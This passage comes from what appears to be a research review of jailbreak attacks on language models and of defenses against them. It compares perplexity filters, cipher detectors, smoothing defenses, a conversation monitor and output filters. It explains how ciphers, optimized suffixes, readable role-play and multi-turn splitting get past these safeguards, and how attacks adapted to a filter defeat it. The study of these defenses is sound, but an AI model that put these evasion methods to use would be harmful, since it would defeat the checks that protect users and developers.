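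Jailbreaks that added more text reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A value of 1 would mean that a longer jailbreak always reduced accuracy more than a shorter one. The pattern held separately for ciphers and for other jailbreaks. Perplexity had no clear relationship with the loss of accuracy once the researchers accounted for length (0.13, p = 0.50).

Length itself may not cause the loss. Zhu and colleagues used it as a stand-in for complexity, because elaborate ciphers and layered instructions also take up more tokens. Many-shot prompting caused little loss in the earlier study despite its length, which suggests that how much work a prompt requires of the model matters more than how long it is. A model has to decode a cipher before it can answer, but it can read a long list of examples normally.

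The researchers also tested how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's latest classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts and the three models that the classifier protects. Most rarely got past it, whether or not they lowered the quality of the answers. A few complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack got past it almost every time and reduced accuracy very little.

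These rates measure only how often the classifier failed to block an exchange, and some of the exchanges that got through may have contained refusals or useless answers. With 25 prompts, each prompt changes the rate by four percentage points. The accuracy tests used harmless questions, so the researchers had to assume that harmful answers would get worse by a similar amount.

### Do stronger safeguards push attackers toward complexity?

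Zhu and colleagues begin their paper by stating that as safeguards improve, "attackers are pushed toward developing increasingly complex jailbreaks". This is a premise of the study, not a finding. To test it, researchers would need to give similar attackers the same task against weaker and stronger safeguards, then compare the complexity of the successful attacks.

Some evidence supports the claim. Ciphers and word swaps were among the most successful strategies in the public challenge, and the weaknesses reported in January 2026 involved hidden requests and disguised answers. The claim also makes sense because, if a guard classifier recognizes a harmful request in plain language, an attacker has to hide the request or change what it asks for.

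Attackers don't always respond to strong safeguards with disguise. The best reports from the first bounty relied on innocuous rewording, even though the prototype was strict enough to block almost half of ordinary traffic. In Franco's tests on newer Claude models, persuasive requests in readable language worked far more often than standard ciphers. Attackers may try more complex methods when simple ones fail, but these don't necessarily work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the May 2026 study failed against the current classifier despite their complexity.

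The bounties may favor disguise because they reward universal jailbreaks. The same cipher can be applied to any question, whereas an innocent-sounding version of a question usually has to be written for that question alone. Someone who wants only one answer doesn't need a method that works on every question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program required a single prompt that worked on all five of its biology questions. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 that July. Anthropic's bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics.

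Attackers have few believable cover stories for weapons questions, so the results may be weak evidence about hacking or fraud, where harmful requests often look like ordinary work.

The layered ciphers that bounty participants wrote are evidence against the complexity ceiling that Creo and colleagues proposed, at least for skilled people with a financial incentive. They don't show that typical attackers would go to the same trouble.

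Independent tests support the narrower claim that stronger safeguards make jailbreaks more expensive to find. FAR.AI compared four leading models using a program that combined known jailbreak techniques into a huge range of attacks and ran the same tests on each model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was more than $14,000.

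The cost of finding an attack is different from the attack's complexity. An attacker might spend thousands of dollars testing simple prompts before one works, or copy an elaborate prompt from a public forum for free. Some of the techniques that broke the weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

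## Tests of detectors that look for unusual text

If jailbreaks usually looked strange, a developer could block them without working out what is being requested. Some detectors take this approach and score a prompt's surface complexity. Some of these catch nearly every attack of the kind they were designed for, but they miss most readable jailbreaks and can flag harmless text that looks odd.

### How a perplexity filter works

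The best-known detector of this kind is the perplexity filter. It uses a small language model, often GPT-2, to calculate how improbable a prompt is, and flags any prompt that scores above a threshold.

Perplexity is a kind of average, so a lot of ordinary text can mask a strange passage. Suppose a prompt contains 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and 20 strange ones, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. Its perplexity is:

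exp(0.8 × ln 20 + 0.2 × ln 5,000) ≈ exp(4.1) ≈ 60

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would let this prompt through, although a fifth of it is gibberish.

A windowed filter scores short stretches of the prompt separately, for example ten tokens at a time, and flags the prompt if any stretch scores above the threshold. In this example, a window containing only strange tokens would have a perplexity of 5,000. But a harmless prompt now has many chances to trigger the filter, and one unusual name or line of code may be enough. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a finer-grained method that evaluates each token along with its context.

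### Catching optimized suffixes

Perplexity filters work best on optimized suffixes, which are usually gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with the suffix-search program published by Zou and colleagues, and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some of the rest still had the search program's harmless starting text instead of an optimized suffix.

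The researchers also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, which gives the model little context for its predictions. High scores were especially common among prompts with code, math, misspelled English or words from other languages.

To reduce these false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. A suffix is added to a complete request, so prompts with suffixes are seldom as short as the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set, and its overall scores imply that it flagged hardly any ordinary prompts. But it caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had about the same perplexity as normal text.

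Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one with five small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard list of harmful requests, so by design the filters let through every request on the list when it had no suffix. At most 1% of the suffix attacks got past either filter.

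The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6% and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from about 2% to 16%, depending on the model used to measure perplexity. Jain and colleagues concluded that these were too many harmless requests for a chatbot to reject, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

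A better threshold can reduce the false alarms. NVIDIA includes two perplexity rules in NeMo Guardrails, its software for adding safeguards to chatbots. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, one rule checks the beginning and end of a prompt separately, catching 49 of 50 suffix attacks and flagging only 0.04% of prompts that aren't jailbreaks. A fair test of the catch rate would use new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50, which guaranteed that 49 would reach it.

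*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared real queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with 128 strings from a similar search program. The strings were meant to help a model's owner identify it, not to jailbreak it. A small model's perplexity scores separated the strings from the real queries almost perfectly.

NVIDIA's other rule flags long, predictable prompts, nearly the opposite of what the first rule flags. It scores each prompt by dividing its length by its perplexity, and a high score triggers the flag. Jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data scored 90 on average, compared with 27 for other prompts, though the highest score, 3,419, belonged to a prompt that wasn't labeled a jailbreak. With a threshold of 90, the rule catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of other prompts. This fits the evidence from real conversations that length is only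 a weak sign of a jailbreak.

The results also differ widely between attack methods when all the attacks come from programs. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) describes a test that removed the 20% of attack prompts with the highest perplexity. Only 213 of the optimized-suffix prompts remained, compared with at least 1,038 prompts from each of three methods that produce more fluent text.

### Catching ciphers

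Encoded text doesn't always have high perplexity, even though it looks strange to people. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones. They propose measuring the average number of characters per token instead.

Their method relies on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens before a model processes it. A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word but breaks an unfamiliar string into small pieces. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o's tokenizer divided 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, about 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple letter-substitution cipher took 294 tokens, about 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags text that averages fewer than 2.92 characters per token.

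Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. It classified more than 99% of the texts correctly with each of four tokenizers. It worked on passages as short as three tokens, so a version that checks a prompt in small sections can find a short piece of cipher inside normal text. The filter adds almost no computation, because a model has to divide its input into tokens anyway.

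The test was easier than real use in some ways. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same prompts they tested, and all five encodings were well known. The filter checks only whether a text looks encoded, so it would flag a programmer's harmless encoded data as readily as an attack. It would probably miss a code that replaces dangerous words with ordinary ones, one of the strategies that succeeded in Anthropic's public challenge.

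### Code and other languages

Some users get more false alarms than others. NVIDIA warns that both its rules will produce "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code", but it doesn't say how many more. Alon and Kamfonas also saw high scores for code but didn't give a separate error rate for it.

There are better figures for other languages. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a filter that scores a prompt by how often its short sequences of tokens appear in a large collection of text. The researchers tried it on harmful requests from a standard test set, in English and in translation:

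| Language | Share of requests the filter rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0% |

All the requests were harmful, but the filter rejected almost none of the English ones, so it was triggered by the language and not by the harm. It would presumably reject many harmless Finnish messages too. The result for Chinese shows that a filter won't necessarily be too strict with every language other than English, and that it may reject nothing in some of them.

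Counting characters per token can also misclassify ordinary Chinese and Arabic text as a cipher, because such text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by adding a second tokenizer, trained mostly on English, which helps identify text in other scripts. They didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

A measuring model that knows more languages would probably make fewer mistakes. Without one, a company that blocks every flagged prompt could refuse far more requests from Finnish speakers than from English speakers.

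### Attackers who know about the filter

The tests described so far used attacks not designed to get past the filter. Jain and colleagues also changed the suffix search to reward low perplexity as well as compliance. With a small reward for low perplexity, almost all the new suffixes got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. With a larger reward, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. Shorter suffixes got past the windowed filter more often, about a third of the time.

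Jain and colleagues concluded that the search programs of 2023 struggled to meet both goals at once, but warned that better programs might succeed. Attacks adapted to the token-sequence filter did much better, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* found that the filter reduced their success only slightly.

Attackers can also adapt without a search program. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested whether defenses could stop a model from ever writing the word "purple", a deliberately simple task. Real defenses can fail because they define harm poorly or because they don't enforce their definition. In this test the definition is perfect, so any failure must come from enforcement.

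The researchers trained three small open models to avoid the word, and the models did so on at least 99% of ordinary questions designed to elicit it. The researchers then added a perplexity filter and attacked the models with optimized suffixes. The table shows how often the models avoided the word.

| Model | Ordinary suffixes | Attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0% |
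| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 24.2% |

The adapted attack exploited the averaging in the perplexity formula. Nearly all the new prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the harmless questions, so no perplexity threshold could have separated the attacks from ordinary use. Adding prompt length to the detection rule, as Alon and Kamfonas had done, wouldn't have helped either.

This is strong evidence against the plain filter but weaker evidence against the windowed version. The gibberish was still in the prompts, so a filter that scored short stretches might have found it. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the defense and the model. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot would know less, although this weakness follows from the formula and doesn't depend on any secret.

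Another defense, in which a second model paraphrases the prompt, also did badly once attackers knew about it. The three models avoided the word only 10% to 38% of the time, compared with almost 100% under ordinary suffix attacks. The paraphrase was meant to destroy the suffix, but attackers could get the paraphrasing model to preserve it.

### Six defenses and their assumptions

Attackers don't need to adapt their jailbreaks to a filter for unusual text if the jailbreaks already read like ordinary text. The audit *Breaking the Assumptions* tested six defenses against readable jailbreaks, using six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, the researchers identified the assumption about attacks that each defense depends on and predicted what would happen if readable jailbreaks broke it.

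The first five defenses were tested on 100 prompts, including role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. The sixth was tested on conversations that split a harmful request across four messages. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, judged the answers. Without any defense, the 100 prompts had an average success rate of 13.3%.

| Defense | Assumption about attacks | Prediction if the assumption is false | Result |
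|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM: makes ten copies of the prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote on the answers | Small changes to the text break them | Success stays at or above the undefended rate | 15.2% success |
| Erase-and-Check: deletes text from the end and checks what remains | The attack is a block of text at the end | Deleting more text makes no difference | 13.2% success, however much text it deletes |
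| Self-Denoised Smoothing: hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in and repeats this for a vote | Filling the gaps removes the attack but keeps the meaning | The model restores the attack | 10.7% success |
| Semantic Smoothing: rewords the prompt seven times and takes a vote | Rewording breaks them | The new versions keep the harmful request | 16.0% success |
| Perplexity filter | They look improbable | Almost no detections at any threshold | No detections; 11.5% success |
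| Conversation monitor: keeps a running score of how harmful the messages look | The score rises during an attack | Alarms are rare, late or no better than chance | Caught 12.1% of jailbreaks |

Most of the defenses had done well on the attacks they were built for. SmoothLLM, for example, had reduced the success rate of optimized suffixes to below 1% when it changed 10% of the characters. Changing a few letters can ruin a precisely optimized string, but it doesn't change the meaning of a role-play scenario. Semantic Smoothing and Self-Denoised Smoothing are designed to preserve the prompt's meaning, so they also preserve any attack that lies in that meaning.

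Erase-and-Check has a mathematical guarantee for harmful requests with an added suffix. If the suffix is no longer than the amount of text the defense can delete, one of the shortened versions will be the original request, so the defense should do at least as well as its checker would on that request alone. The guarantee doesn't apply to a readable jailbreak, which has no such suffix. Deleting as much as half of the prompt, about 198 tokens on average, had no effect on the success rate.

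The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, but the records come from only 100 prompts, each combined with six models and five thresholds. The filter scores only the prompt, so changing the model doesn't affect the result, and a prompt that scores below the lowest threshold also scores below the others. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of readable jailbreaks, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%.

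The researchers also used their own version of the filter instead of the classifier Alon and Kamfonas had trained. They tested it only on readable prompts, so a filter that didn't work at all would also have caught none of them. Still, the result isn't surprising, since Alon and Kamfonas had caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in their own test.

The comparison of success rates is less reliable. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so no defense could improve their results. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the other two models, Microsoft's Phi-4, which complied with 24% of the prompts, and IBM's Granite 4.1, which complied with 56%.

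The results also varied between runs for reasons unrelated to the defenses. Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% in the perplexity filter test, even though the filter never blocked anything. The researchers argue that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe because its rate rose to 38%, but that 14-point rise is about as large as the 13-point drop with the filter that blocked nothing. Granite's drop from 56% to 28% with Self-Denoised Smoothing is harder to dismiss as noise, so that defense may have helped one model.

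### The conversation monitor

The monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* keeps a running total of the evidence from all the messages in a conversation:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ, the score for message i, is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The running total of these scores starts at 0 and can't fall below it, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 3, for example, four messages that each score +1 would set off the alarm, but messages that score −1, +1, −1 and +1 would not, because the total would never rise above 1.

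In theory, this rule detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. But it only works if messages in an attack tend to have positive scores. If an attacker splits a request into polite, harmless-looking questions, the total score may never rise.

The researchers ran the monitor on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. It flagged 306 of these, or 12.1%, and 523 of the other 3,474, or 15.1%. The monitor was therefore slightly less likely to flag a conversation when the jailbreak succeeded than when it didn't.

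The 15.1% may not be a real false positive rate. The researchers counted a conversation as clean if it didn't end in a jailbreak, and the test seems to have consisted entirely of attempted attacks. Some of the 523 alarms may therefore have been correct warnings about attempts that failed. This could explain why the monitor raised the most alarms on Gemma 4, one of the hardest models to jailbreak. A test with ordinary conversations would show how often the monitor flags innocent users.

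The developers of the original monitor reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. They didn't specify a rule for combining the scores, so the researchers supplied one. The researchers scored messages by keywords in half of their tests and with a language model in the other half, but the published result combines the two. A keyword scorer would probably miss politely worded questions. The 12.1% therefore shows that this version failed on these attacks, but another monitor could do much better. In the study by Husieva and Alvarez, for example, signs of harm inside the model became clearer as an attack went on.

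### Few attacks among many conversations

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles a million conversations, including 1,000 attacks, and that 5% of the attacks use optimized suffixes. Its filter flags 90% of the suffix attacks and 1% of all other conversations, including the other attacks. It would then flag about 55 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations.

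| Type of conversation | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Other attacks | 950 | 1% | About 10 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |

The filter finds about 55 attacks among roughly 10,000 alarms, so a reviewer would have to read more than 180 conversations for each attack found. It also misses about 945 of the 1,000 attacks.

A 1% false positive rate is fairly strict. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) focuses on how detectors perform at rates of 1% or less, because safety systems in real use can't tolerate many false alarms. But if a 1% rate applies to each message instead of each conversation, a harmless conversation of ten messages would have a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming the chances are independent.

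Reducing false alarms helps the reviewer but doesn't find more attacks. If the filter flagged only 0.04% of harmless conversations, as NVIDIA reports for its suffix rule, it would raise about 400 false alarms, and about one alarm in eight would be real. The filter would still miss 945 attacks. Catching every suffix attack instead of 90% would stop only five more of them.

The filter's value therefore depends mainly on how many attackers use suffixes. If half of the 1,000 attacks used them, the filter would find about 455 of the 1,000. Nobody knows the true share, but Cisco Talos found mostly plain claims of permission in the hackers' logs it studied. A detector that caught 90% of attacks of every kind, with the same 1% false positive rate, would find 900 attacks among about 10,900 alarms. That is 16 times as many attacks as the filter found in the original example, for a similar amount of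 reviewing.

### A cheap first layer

The best argument for these filters is that they need little computation and stop some attacks very reliably. Checking every prompt with a language model can take a lot of computation, and NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends its perplexity rules as a faster, lighter alternative. In NVIDIA's tests, the rules took an average of 115 to 157 milliseconds on a graphics processor and two to three seconds on an ordinary processor. The character-counting method needs even less computation because it doesn't use a second model.

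Blocking suffixes also removes one of the few attacks that a program can produce in bulk with little human effort. An attacker who has to write readable prompts or adapt the suffix search to the filter needs more skill or computing power. The benefit may be modest, though, because a program can generate persuasive or paraphrased prompts, which a perplexity filter won't flag.

In one of two possible arrangements, the cheap filter decides which prompts the better, more expensive detector examines. This saves money, but any attack the filter misses never reaches that detector. In the invented example, the expensive detector would examine only 1% of conversations and never receive 945 of the attacks. Anthropic has used a cheap first check successfully, but its check looks inside the model for signs of harm, so it can respond to readable attacks too.

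In the other arrangement, the better detector examines every prompt, and the cheap filter provides an additional check. This saves less money, but it takes advantage of the filter's ability to recognize encoded text. According to Zychlinski and Kainan, safeguards often fail to interpret encoded text that the main model can read. The filter could flag such text, and the developer could then decode it or send it for closer inspection instead of refusing it outright.

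A lightweight filter can also fail unnoticed. NVIDIA's software lets requests through if its detector is unavailable. It logs the failure but doesn't return an error, so NVIDIA advises developers to monitor the detector and combine it with other safeguards.

### Detectors that judge the request or the answer

A detector can instead judge what a prompt asks for or what the model says in reply. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard Jailbreak Detect* converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier decides whether it resembles a jailbreak. NVIDIA says that false positives and missed attacks occurred on less than 1% of the examples it evaluated. Those examples included harmless prompts, so the share of jailbreaks missed could be higher. NVIDIA validated the detector only on English prompts and says it performs well on "many current public jailbreak attacks",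 so the figure may not apply to new attacks.

Changing a perplexity filter's threshold does not make an ordinary sentence more unusual, but guard classifiers can learn to recognize harmful subjects in many different wordings. Ordinary paraphrases often got past one such classifier in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Still, guard classifiers can respond to readable attacks, and developers can train them on the ones they miss.

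Detectors that judge content also raise false alarms. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared commercial safeguards and found that they often flagged harmless requests as threats, especially requests to review code. Programmers can therefore have trouble with both kinds of detector, since those that look for unusual text can flag code as improbable and those that judge content can flag questions about flaws in code as hacking.

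*SelfGuard* (2026) measured similar mistakes in four detectors for prompts that can include images. Each detector wrongly flagged between 7% and 34% of 218 harmless role-play prompts, and between 18% and 82% of another 218 harmless prompts with sensitive wording. The researchers chose these prompts for their difficulty, so the rates on everyday conversations would be much lower. The results show that a detector meant to judge intent may still rely on alarming words or a familiar role-play format.

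A detector that checks the model's answer avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need to recognize each attack. A persona, a suffix and a polite lie can all lead to the same harmful instructions. If the forbidden output is the word "purple", a program only has to search every answer for the word and block it. Kim and colleagues argue that filters on prompts will always leave a gap for attackers because these filters don't examine the output directly.

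How well the approach works depends on how it defines a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test, to filter a Llama 2 model's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions, and it rejected 64.3% of the answers. A tool that scores text for toxicity didn't reduce the model's performance on the same questions, but toxicity scores can miss harmful text that is politely worded.
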